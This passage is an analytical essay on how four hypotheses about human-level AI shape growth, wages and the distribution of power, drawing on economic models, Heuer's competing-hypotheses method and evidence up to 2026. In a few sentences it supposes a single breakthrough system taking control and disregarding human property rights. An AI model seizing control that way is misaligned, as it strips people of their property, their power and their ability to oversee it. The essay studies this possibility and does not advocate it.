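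### What most of the disagreement depends on

Sarma and colleagues divide disputes about AI into those over what current methods can achieve, how fast the results spread, and how fast capabilities grow once AI helps to improve them. The two essays of April 2025 seem to disagree about all three, but some of these disagreements depend on others. The joint essay lets us change one assumption at a time, as Sandberg recommended for ems.

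Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they became convinced companies would build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, they would give up their framework for that case. Kokotajlo and colleagues would expect roughly the gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe if they became convinced that nobody would build and deploy it in that time. The two sides therefore largely agree on what would follow from strong AGI, but disagree about whether it is coming soon. They could still dispute what counts as deployment, since governments might keep a finished system out of hospitals and courts for years. *AI 2027* barely depends on that kind of adoption, because until July 2027 the only adopter that matters in its scenario is OpenBrain itself, which has every reason to hurry.

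Most of the difference rests on the premise that a developer can produce strong AGI inside its own data centres, without waiting for slow experience from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise, and expect real-world experience to limit the speed of progress even if AI does most AI research. They add that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

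A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of the remaining progress that needs ordinary time in the outside world, and suppose that automated research makes everything else m times faster. The overall speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

With m = 50, as in September 2027 of the scenario, and s = 1%, progress is about 34 times faster, so ten years' worth takes less than four months. It takes 14 months if s is 10% and about five years if s is 50%. In that last case, even infinitely fast research in the data centre would hardly shorten the time. By comparison, moving the superhuman coder's arrival from 2027 to 2030 delays the scenario's events by three years but changes little else.

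Nobody has measured s, and it probably differs between kinds of work. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, so it may need less outside experience than almost any other profession. This makes the early steps of *AI 2027*, in which coding agents speed up the search for better algorithms, easier to believe than the last, in which OpenBrain's system is much better than the best human at every mental task by December 2027. For some of those tasks, such as arguing a court case, people find out only months or years later whether they did well, and more computing won't shorten the wait.

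## What do the hypotheses imply for growth, wages and power when set side by side?

Hanson measures how often his em economy doubles, while *AI 2027* measures how fast AI research progresses, so their results aren't directly comparable. Economists have a simple equation for output that can represent both scenarios, as well as accumulated software and a single breakthrough.

### One equation for four kinds of machine

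The equation is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, everything the economy produces in a year. K is capital, such as buildings and equipment, and L is labour. A is productivity, which rises when someone finds a better way to use the same inputs. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how strongly output responds to extra capital. In a competitive economy, a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and a common value is one third.

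With a = 1/3, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The next doubling takes twice as much new capital and again adds only 26%. An economy with a fixed workforce therefore can't grow quickly just by building more equipment. If capital and labour both double, output doubles.

If machines can do people's work, then L = H + M, where H is the number of human workers and M the number of machine workers, each as productive as one human. The economist Anton Korinek uses a slightly more general version of this model. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) divides history by which input was scarce. Land was scarce in farming societies, so extra people drove wages down to subsistence. In industrial societies labour was scarce, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. If factories can make machine workers, labour will also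 stop being scarce.

This equation uses the same term, M, for an em, a collection of office programs, a breakthrough system and a trained model. Korinek assumes that robots will soon take over physical work too. This is an extra assumption, because the definition of human-level AI used here covers only mental work.

### Why growth speeds up when factories can make workers

If machine workers greatly outnumber people, doubling the economy's wealth (the combined value of K and M) doubles both capital and workers, and so doubles output. The ratio of output to wealth therefore stays constant as the economy grows, whereas it would fall with a fixed human workforce.

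Suppose yearly output is 0.4 times total wealth. If owners reinvest half of output and nothing wears out, wealth grows at 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in ln 2 / 0.2 ≈ 3.5 years. If the ratio of output to wealth is 4, wealth grows at 200% a year and doubles in ln 2 / 2 years, or about four months. Wear and tear matters much more in the slower economy. If a tenth of all wealth wears out every year, the slower economy's doubling time rises from 3.5 to 7 years, while the faster economy's barely changes. The monthly doubling that Hanson inferred from how fast factories can reproduce themselves would need a ratio of about 17.

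The ratio depends on the price of a machine worker, c. If investors divide their money between capital and workers in the most productive way, the ratio is proportional to 1/c^(1−a). With a = 1/3, the price has to fall by a factor of about 32 to raise the ratio from 0.4 to 4. Once machines can do all the work, the type of AI therefore affects growth mainly through the cost of adding another worker.

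### The ceiling on wages

A machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage for any work it can do, as with the payroll clerk in the first section. This cost includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

In the slower economy above, a dollar of wealth earns 40 cents a year. A machine worker that costs $100,000 must therefore bring in $40,000 a year, ignoring electricity, and a person who does the same work can't charge more than that. If the machine's price falls by a factor of 32, to about $3,160, a dollar of wealth earns $4 a year, so the machine must bring in about $12,600. Its price has fallen by 97%, but the ceiling on wages by only 68%, because investors have so many other profitable things to build.

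### Machines that help workers and then replace them

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson used a related model to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and later push them down. He assumed that the economy needs many kinds of job, and that doing one better makes the others more valuable. A computer that handles the payroll replaces a clerk, but it also makes the sales manager more productive. Computers first replace people in the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. As computers get cheaper, they replace people in the remaining jobs one after another.

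In this model, wage growth equals growth in output per person minus the rate at which people's share of jobs shrinks. Suppose output per person grows by 3% a year and computers take over one percentage point of all jobs each year. When people still do 90% of the jobs, losing one point shrinks their share by about 1%, so wages rise by about 2%. When people do only 10%, losing one point shrinks their share by 10%, so wages fall by 7%. Steady automation can therefore raise wages for decades and then lower them.

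Hanson chose cautious numbers. Without machine intelligence, the economy in his model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With machine intelligence, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. If people will always pay for some services that only humans can provide, and these make up 5% of the economy, the doubling time is 27 months.

Most of this acceleration comes from his assumption that computer prices keep halving every two years. If they stopped falling, his formula would give growth of only 4.3% even with machine intelligence, because he also assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output, unlike in the equation above. He also made a less cautious version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, reducing the share of income that depends on human labour from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24%, growth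 never settles at a steady rate. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumptions, the model is better evidence that growth could speed up than of how much it would.

The paper also mentions Hanson's projection from economic history, made with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That date has passed without any such change. This counts against the projection, but not against the model, which describes what would happen if machines could do people's jobs.

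### Is there a limit to how hard human tasks are?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more than adding up a column of numbers. In its model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises exponentially. Wages depend largely on whether there is a limit to how much computing human tasks need. There might be one, because a brain can do only a finite amount of computing.

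If there is no maximum, people always have something left to do. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, faster automation would raise long-run wage growth up to a point, with wages growing fastest if that share shrinks by 9% a year. Above 18% a year, investors can't build capital fast enough to keep human labour scarce, and wages collapse even though people always have some tasks left.

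In the two scenarios where machines eventually can do everything, they reach that point after 20 or 5 years. Wages in the 20-year scenario grow slightly, then collapse before machines get there. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In both, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Korinek and Suh took the two dates from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so these are conditional results, not forecasts. The 18% also depends on an assumed output-to-wealth ratio of 0.5. With a ratio of 4, their formula has the economy doubling about every four months.

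In the fourth scenario, many tasks are automated quickly, but a long tail of harder tasks takes much longer. This might happen if AI took over office work quickly while robots lagged far behind. Wages collapse early, as in the 5-year scenario, but recover around year nine, when the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again. A person who lost her job in year three would wait about six years for that recovery.

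Wages can also fall sharply with very little warning. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. Wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% shortly afterwards.

All four hypotheses imply a maximum, or something close to one, because each describes machines that can do nearly all mental work. Business as usual would continue only if such machines don't arrive, physical work resists automation, or people refuse to hand over some tasks.

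### Bottlenecks slow growth and can raise wages

The equation at the start adds all work together, so a million machine accountants could make up for one missing plumber. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead treats tasks as *weak links*, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Korinek and Suh do the same.

Suppose, for example, that machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities while people do the other 10% as before. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and Suh use in their scenarios, output rises only tenfold. If everyone who lost a task moves into the remaining 10%, ten times as many people do those tasks, and output can rise a hundredfold. Nearly all of the income then goes to workers, because their labour is the only input still in short supply. So when human labour is the bottleneck, workers can become rich even if investors are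 disappointed.

Workers lose out if the bottleneck is land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labor has lost all its scarcity value. But if machines also automate research, productivity rises and can lift wages again after a collapse. Output in the model eventually becomes infinite, which Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to prevent in practice.

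Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with better machines for the tasks they had already automated. If the historical pattern continues, Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic.

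The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks Jones and Tonetti are too cautious. After a talk by Jones whose fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, he wrote that he expected at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The dispute is largely about when machines will take over the last human tasks, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once that happens.

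It is less clear whether machines will ever do so. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that if every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power keeps growing, machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on. People may keep jobs that growth can manage without, such as hospitality and live performance. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that things people find easy, like seeing and walking, can be very hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If no amount of computing power can automate even one essential physical task, people keep doing it. If automating the task is possible but takes a great deal of computing power, they keep it only while computing power is limited. The type of AI doesn't settle this question, because an em and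 a trained model both need a robot body to fix a pipe.

### Would wages end up above or below today's?

Restrepo agrees that labour's share of income falls to zero, but he thinks total wages end up higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers left the AGI economy and went back to producing things the old way. If they could earn more that way, their leaving would raise total output. But production in a competitive economy is already as efficient as possible, so this can't happen, and workers must earn at least their old wages.

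This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two start from different economies. Restrepo's original economy contains only labour, so his workers can leave with everything they need. Today's workers also use tractors, offices and land that belong to other people, and the owners could earn more by renting them out for machines to use. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse equal what people would earn with no capital, which is the least any group of workers could earn by leaving.

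Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her land, but it would do little for her tenant, who pays rent rather than receiving it.

Wages and labour's share of income can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. This fits the early stage of both Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's, in which automation raises wages because people still do essential work, but it gives no reason to expect that wages will hold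 up in the later stage.

### The four hypotheses in one table

The words in italics show whether each result comes from the hypothesis itself or needs an added assumption about competition, ownership, law or hardware.

| Outcome | Emulation | Accumulated software | Single breakthrough | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of transition | Abrupt (*hypothesis, hardware*) | Gradual and slow (*hypothesis*) | Abrupt (*hypothesis, hardware*) | In steps (*hypothesis*), with the pace of adoption open (*competition, law*) |
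| Wages for work the machine can do | Near the cost of running an em (*competition, law*) | Near the cost of running and adapting programs (*competition, law*) | Down to the price the owner sets (*ownership, law*) | Between running cost and the developer's price (*competition, law*) |
| Who owns the gains | Investors, whether or not ems are free (*competition, ownership*) | Many software firms and their customers (*competition*) | The team, or the system itself (*ownership*) | Owners of weights and hardware (*ownership, law*) |
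| Number of powerful actors | Many (*competition*) | Many (*hypothesis, competition*) | One, if its lead lasts (*competition*) | A few developers (*hypothesis*), or more if they publish weights (*law*) |
| Effect of theft or copying | The thief gets a skilled person who may refuse to work (*hypothesis*) | The thief gets one tool among thousands (*hypothesis*) | The leader gets a rival (*hypothesis, hardware*) | The thief gets a workforce (*hypothesis, hardware*) |
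| Human-likeness of the new workers | Very high (*hypothesis*) | Low (*hypothesis*) | Unknown | Human in speech, uncertain in motives (*hypothesis*) |

### Which results need an added assumption?

The assumption about hardware is the easiest to miss. Restrepo distinguishes two ways the transition could go. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the computers, wages change smoothly as firms build more computers. If computers are plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate the job, each discovery spreads immediately, and the wages of the people affected can drop suddenly.

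An abrupt transition to ems, or to a breakthrough system, requires plentiful computers. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers could run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. His figure for the world's computers seems to date from 2023 and is surely too low by now, but even a hundred times as much capacity would supply at most 10 million workers, in a world with billions. If somebody got the first em working tomorrow, ems would spread about as fast as factories could make chips. So would a breakthrough system, unless it needed much less computation than a brain.

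The effect on wages depends on competition between sellers of AI. If one company has the only machine that can do a clerk's work for $2 an hour, it only has to undercut the lowest wage clerks will accept, so it has no reason to charge as little as $2. If clerks' next best job pays $12, the company can charge almost $12, and clerks' wages end up at about $12.

Laws can hold wages up under any hypothesis. Korinek points out that judges, lawmakers and company officers currently have to be human. Korinek and Suh show that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. They also calculate what happens if a government slows automation to maximise wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it has to intervene from year 14, and wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all the output it could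 have had.

The type of AI may affect which laws people pass. Voters might feel sorry for ems and support a minimum wage that covered them, which would also raise the ceiling on human wages. They seem unlikely to do the same for software such as a payroll program.

Whether ems are owned or free affects the economic results less than one might expect. Suppose there are nine machine workers for every human and capital receives a third of all income. The machines then earn 60% of income and the humans just under 7%. That 60% counts as wages if the machines are free ems and as profit for their owners if they are trained models. But when a reader asked Hanson why he had assumed slavery, he replied in his 1998 email *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he hadn't, and that his results didn't depend on it. As the paper explains, an owner collects a worker's earnings directly,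 while a lender collects them from a free em who, like the contract lawyer's copies, is paying off a loan. With strong competition, she has little left after her debts and electricity bill. Freedom would still matter a great deal to her, since she could choose her work and friends.

Developers of trained models could keep more than an ordinary return, partly because the law protects their secrets. Korinek describes intellectual property as artificial scarcity and proposes that society reconsider it if AGI makes new ideas abundant.

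Under every hypothesis, the number of powerful actors depends on how long a leader keeps its advantage. Suppose a group owns 1% of the world's wealth and is the only one with cheap machine workers. Its wealth grows at 200% a year and everyone else's at 20%, as in the examples above. The group owns about 6% of the world's wealth after one year and 69% after three. It could equally be a city of ems or an AI company. This calculation assumes that the group can obtain land, energy and parts unopposed, which is a strong assumption over three years. A long lead is most likely after a breakthrough and least likely with accumulated software.

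Theft shortens a lead, but stolen weights are of little use to someone with only a few chips. A thief who wants to cause harm, though, may not need many copies of a system, or one with a complete set of skills. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Rapid growth needs machines that can do nearly everything, whereas an attacker can do great damage with a system that is superhuman only at software, by breaking into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Accumulated software and trained models carry more of this risk than ems, because people can use them long before they are complete.

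The results for human-likeness come from the hypotheses alone. Human-likeness isn't in the equation, so it affects growth and wages only if it changes what workers will agree to or what laws people pass.

### Which conclusions survive a change of hypothesis?

Wages have a ceiling under each hypothesis, as long as employers can buy the machines and the law allows it. The level of that ceiling varies with competition, so a figure such as $2 an hour doesn't carry over from one hypothesis to another.

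Hanson concludes that people in an em economy would have to live on what they own rather than what they earn. His conclusion also holds if the new workers are programs. The exception is when one system takes control under the single-breakthrough hypothesis, because property would then protect people only if that system respected it.

Human-level AI would tend to speed up growth, but only if AI workers and robots are cheap and there is no lasting bottleneck. A hypothesis about the type of AI implies at most the first of these conditions, that AI workers are cheap. Even then, whether the economy doubles in years or in months depends on costs that none of the four hypotheses specifies.

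Ordinary people lose the power to stop the economy by refusing to work. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world nobody would miss us. Machines would take over the work that growth depends on, and his examples of such work include policing and national security. A government would then no longer need its citizens' labour or their help in controlling other citizens. This follows from all four hypotheses if machines can also do the physical part of the work, but under the emulation hypothesis the new police and soldiers would be emulated people, who could refuse an order.

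## Which hypotheses does the evidence up to 2026 favour?

The results in the last section are all conditional. Nobody has built human-level AI yet, so we can't check directly which hypothesis is right, but we can look at the machines people have built so far, what they earn and how they improve. People can easily read this evidence as support for what they already believe. For example, someone who expects human-level AI to be a trained model can point to the success of chatbots, while someone who expects it to be accumulated software can reply that a chatbot is one more useful tool.

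### Heuer's matrix

Heuer (1999), who wrote about intelligence analysis for the CIA, designed a procedure for this kind of problem. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he says that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the information supports it, and stop if it does. They don't notice that most of this information would support other answers equally well.

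Heuer's remedy is a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst notes how well each piece of evidence, taken in turn, fits each hypothesis. Heuer compares some evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to decide which illness it is. His worked example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he would not retaliate is useless, because he might say so either way. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

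The analyst then deletes the useless rows and reads down each column, looking for reasons to reject that column's hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest items against it is probably the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong, and lists future events that would show the conclusion was mistaken.

Heuer also warns against rejecting a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet, and this warning applies to the emulation hypothesis. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but we would expect that in 2026 whether the first em arrives in 2060 or never.

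### Does the matrix help?

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had just completed training in the method and had to use it. The others worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

The analysts read about a prisoner who belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the local population. They were given twelve facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and told how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are independent of one another within each tribe, the probabilities that he belonged to each tribe are about 8, 15, 46 and 31%. The analysts who used Heuer's method were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The experiment gives no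 sign that the method makes analysts more accurate. It doesn't show that the method does harm either, because with so few people the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

The group that used Heuer's method was much better at judging which facts were useful (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ranking, against 0.17 for the group that didn't), but its probabilities were no better. The scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, may be part of the reason. If hypothesis A fits four pieces of evidence very well and one very badly, while hypothesis B hardly fits or contradicts any of them, B wins. The method also gives analysts no way to take account of how common each tribe was to begin with.

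Both groups made the more basic mistake of giving probabilities for the four tribes that didn't add up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted everyone's answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9.

These analysts were mostly beginners, with 14 months of experience on average. They were given all the possible answers, so the test could not show whether Heuer's method helps people think of hypotheses they would have missed, which is another of its purposes. Still, the results suggest using the matrix to choose the evidence and ordinary probability to combine it.

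### The same matrix with probabilities

Heuer allows for this himself. Instead of a plus or minus, an analyst can write in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

new probability of H = (old probability of H × probability of the evidence if H is true) / (the same product, added up over all hypotheses)

Suppose an analyst starts by giving each of the four hypotheses a 25% probability. She first learns that AI systems well below human level earn large revenues, and then that one system can do many unrelated jobs. The probabilities below for each piece of evidence are invented.

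| | Emulation | Accumulated software | Single breakthrough | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of large revenues if true | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the first fact | 5% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Chance of one system doing many jobs if true | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both facts | 5% | 14% | 16% | 65% |

Revenue doesn't help us choose between the accumulated-software and trained-model hypotheses, because we would expect it under both. The second fact easily distinguishes them. Neither fact proves anything alone, but together they are 14.4 times (8 × 1.8) as likely under the trained-model hypothesis as under emulation.

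Someone who disagrees with a number can change it and see how the result changes. An analyst who began with 70% for emulation and 10% for each of the others would end with 25% for emulation and 51% for trained models. A defender of emulation could also object that 0.1 is too low, because ordinary software has earned a great deal for decades and nothing about scanning brains would prevent that. Using 0.4 instead, with equal starting probabilities, gives 16% for emulation and 57% for trained models. Trained models remain the most probable after either change, though their lead narrows.

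The result will look more certain than it is if the analyst counts the same evidence twice or leaves out a fifth hypothesis, "something else". A system that does many jobs can be sold to many industries, which partly explains the large revenues. The numbers in the second row of evidence should therefore be the chance of seeing such a system *given* that revenues are already large. The fifth hypothesis needs a starting probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the analyst starts with 20% for each of the five hypotheses, and gives the evidence chances of 0.4 and 0.5 under "something else", that hypothesis ends at 15% and trained models fall to 55%.

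### What each hypothesis led us to expect

Before looking at real evidence, it helps to write down what each hypothesis would have predicted for the years before human-level AI.

| | Emulation | Accumulated software | Single breakthrough | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of unfinished systems | Almost none for brain models | Large, from many separate products | Small | Large, from a few general models |
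| Gains in ability | Little use until a whole brain works | One task after another | Slow, then a sudden jump | Many tasks at once, with each new model |
| Developers | A few brain projects | Thousands of firms | One team far ahead | A few rivals with similar models |
| Automation of AI research | Little until ems do it | Gradual, tool by tool | Sudden, inside one team | More with each new model |

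The emulation column mostly covers brain projects, because the hypothesis makes few predictions about other software. Chatbots are mainly indirect evidence against it, because the better they get, the less time brain scientists have to reach human-level AI first.

### Revenue and steady gains

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* begins its list of the year's evidence with an explosion in AI revenue. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Annualised figures extrapolate from a recent period, so they can be much higher than what a company earns in a year. Even so, customers clearly pay a lot for systems that can't yet replace most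 workers.

This fits both the accumulated-software and trained-models hypotheses, but it fits the single-breakthrough hypothesis poorly. The way the companies earn the money favours the trained-models hypothesis, because each company sells access to a few general models. If the accumulated-software hypothesis were right, we would expect thousands of separate programs instead.

Gains in ability have been fairly steady. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress sped up from about 9 points a year in the first interval to 12 in the second and 16 in the third. If one insight had produced the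 gain, most of it would have come in a single interval, but none of the three contains more than half.

An index of this kind could hide some uneven progress, because it averages over many abilities and nobody knows whether a one-point gain means as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. 80,000 Hours describes capabilities as having jumped and then flattened out, which sounds less even. Steady progress so far is also weak evidence against a later breakthrough, because someone who expects one next year would expect the index to look much as it does now.

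### Twenty years of automated jobs

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he would like someone to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress. He and Keller Scholl did this themselves. They reasoned that if a new kind of technology had begun to take over work, it should change how fast jobs are automated or which ones are.

Scholl and Hanson compared 832 jobs between 1999 and 2019, using descriptions of what each job involves. Hanson reports in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that 25 simple features explained over half of the differences in how automated the jobs were. The best predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how important it is to repeat the same tasks. The features that predicted automation in 1999 predicted it equally well in 2019. Two measures that other researchers had built of which jobs AI would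 soon automate added no explanatory power once the 25 features were included.

On average, pay and employment did not change in jobs that became more automated. Scholl and Hanson also didn't find a net rise in automation, though Hanson admits that changes in how people use words may hide one. If workers in 2019 expected more from a machine before calling their job "highly automated", the ratings could have stayed flat while the machines improved.

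In 2019, these results were a good answer to people who claimed that deep learning was already transforming work, but they have little diagnostic value, in Heuer's sense, for choosing between the four hypotheses. Scholl and Hanson found slow change of a familiar kind, as the accumulated-software hypothesis predicts. However, the emulation and single-breakthrough hypotheses also predict nothing unusual until emulation or the breakthrough arrives, and the data end before the general models of the 2020s.

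Scholl told Hanson in May 2025 that five more years of data changed the results little. This is somewhat more informative, because a trained model that writes text should affect different jobs from a machine that sets the pace of a production line. If the same 25 features still work as well in 2030, that will be hard to reconcile with the view that trained models are taking over office work.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

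While Scholl and Hanson studied what employers had automated, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied what AI models could do if employers let them. They asked whether AI takes over work in *crashing waves*, where models quickly go from nearly always failing at some task to nearly always succeeding, or in a *rising tide*, where models improve gradually at almost everything.

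The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each job, and used GPT-4 to remove those where a language model would save less than 10% of the time. That left out most physical work. They wrote two realistic examples of each remaining task and gave each example to five models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant that the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits. The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

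Models produced acceptable work about 60% of the time. Their success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would take. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person a week. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months.

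This is a tide because models' success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. At that doubling time, models can handle tasks about nine times as long after a year. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues measured, that year of progress raises the success rate on a task from 20% to about 25%. If the slope were six times as steep, the same progress would raise it to 59%, and the people who do that task for a living would get very little warning.

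METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found something closer to a wave in 170 research and software tasks. Its doubling time was similar, at 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the two studies differ less on the speed of progress than on how workers will experience it. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may depend on how many steps of a task rely on earlier steps. If a program has 20 parts and fails when any one is wrong, a model that gets each part right 95% of the time will succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising that 95% to 99% raises the success rate to 82%. A memo with 20 sentences is usually still usable if one is clumsy, so most office workers could see a tide while programmers see a wave.

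The most important result for the four hypotheses is that general models did acceptable work in every group of jobs. Their average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Under the accumulated-software hypothesis, we would expect programs to do well at the tasks they were written for and fail at the rest. Newer models were also better than older ones of similar size at both short and long tasks, which is hard to explain if progress came from adding one tool at a time. These results show that a trained model's abilities can also spread gradually, so a gradual rise alone does not favour accumulated software.

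"Acceptable" is a low standard, though. For a task that takes an hour, the fitted curves imply that about 63% of results were acceptable, 52% were at least of average quality, and only 28% were superior. Mertens and colleagues project that success rates will reach 80 to 95% by 2029 at the lowest standard, which they describe as a fast scenario because it assumes that recent progress continues. Eliminating most of the remaining errors would take longer. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so getting from 35% failures to 1% would take about five halvings, or 12 to 16 years. Human-level AI, as defined here, has to do the work at least as well as people do, so for jobs where errors have serious consequences, the time needed to reach 1% failures may matter more than the 2029 projection.

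### Rival developers and automated research

The models that Mertens and colleagues tested came from at least eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, IBM, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download the weights of several of these models. No single team kept to itself whatever insight made general language models possible. This counts against the simplest version of the single-breakthrough hypothesis, in which other teams can't follow. It doesn't show how far behind the weaker developers are, and as in the example of the six-month lead, a short lead could still be decisive if the leader's system suddenly improved much faster.

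That makes the automation of AI research especially important. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they are not an independent measurement. 80,000 Hours heads its discussion "AI starts to build itself… maybe", which expresses a similar doubt.

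A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months fits the trained-model hypothesis, in which each new model automates more of the research. It is much faster than we would expect if programmers were adding ordinary tools. It also makes a breakthrough like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* more likely. In that case the AI would be a trained model and power would be unipolar, so the evidence would support two of the columns at once. Heuer recommends rewording hypotheses when the evidence can't separate them, and the useful question here is whether automated research increases the leader's advantage.

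Sarma and colleagues propose that planners who assume human-level AI is far away should revise that assumption if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, or if they can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Anthropic's 26% would be about halfway to the first threshold if "leading" work meant the same as "automating" it, but it probably doesn't.

### How close is brain emulation?

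Brain emulation has made progress, though on a much smaller scale. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) summarises more than a year of interviews and reviews of data. Its main finding is that the biggest obstacle is now a lack of brain measurements, rather than computers or algorithms. Scientists have not yet recorded the activity of every cell in any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

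A brain model needs to include how the neurons connect and how they behave. Mapping the connections is getting cheaper. It cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the summary's projection for 2030 is about $1. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain with 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the connections traced by software would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total is between $100 and $300 per neuron, with over 95% of it spent on checking.

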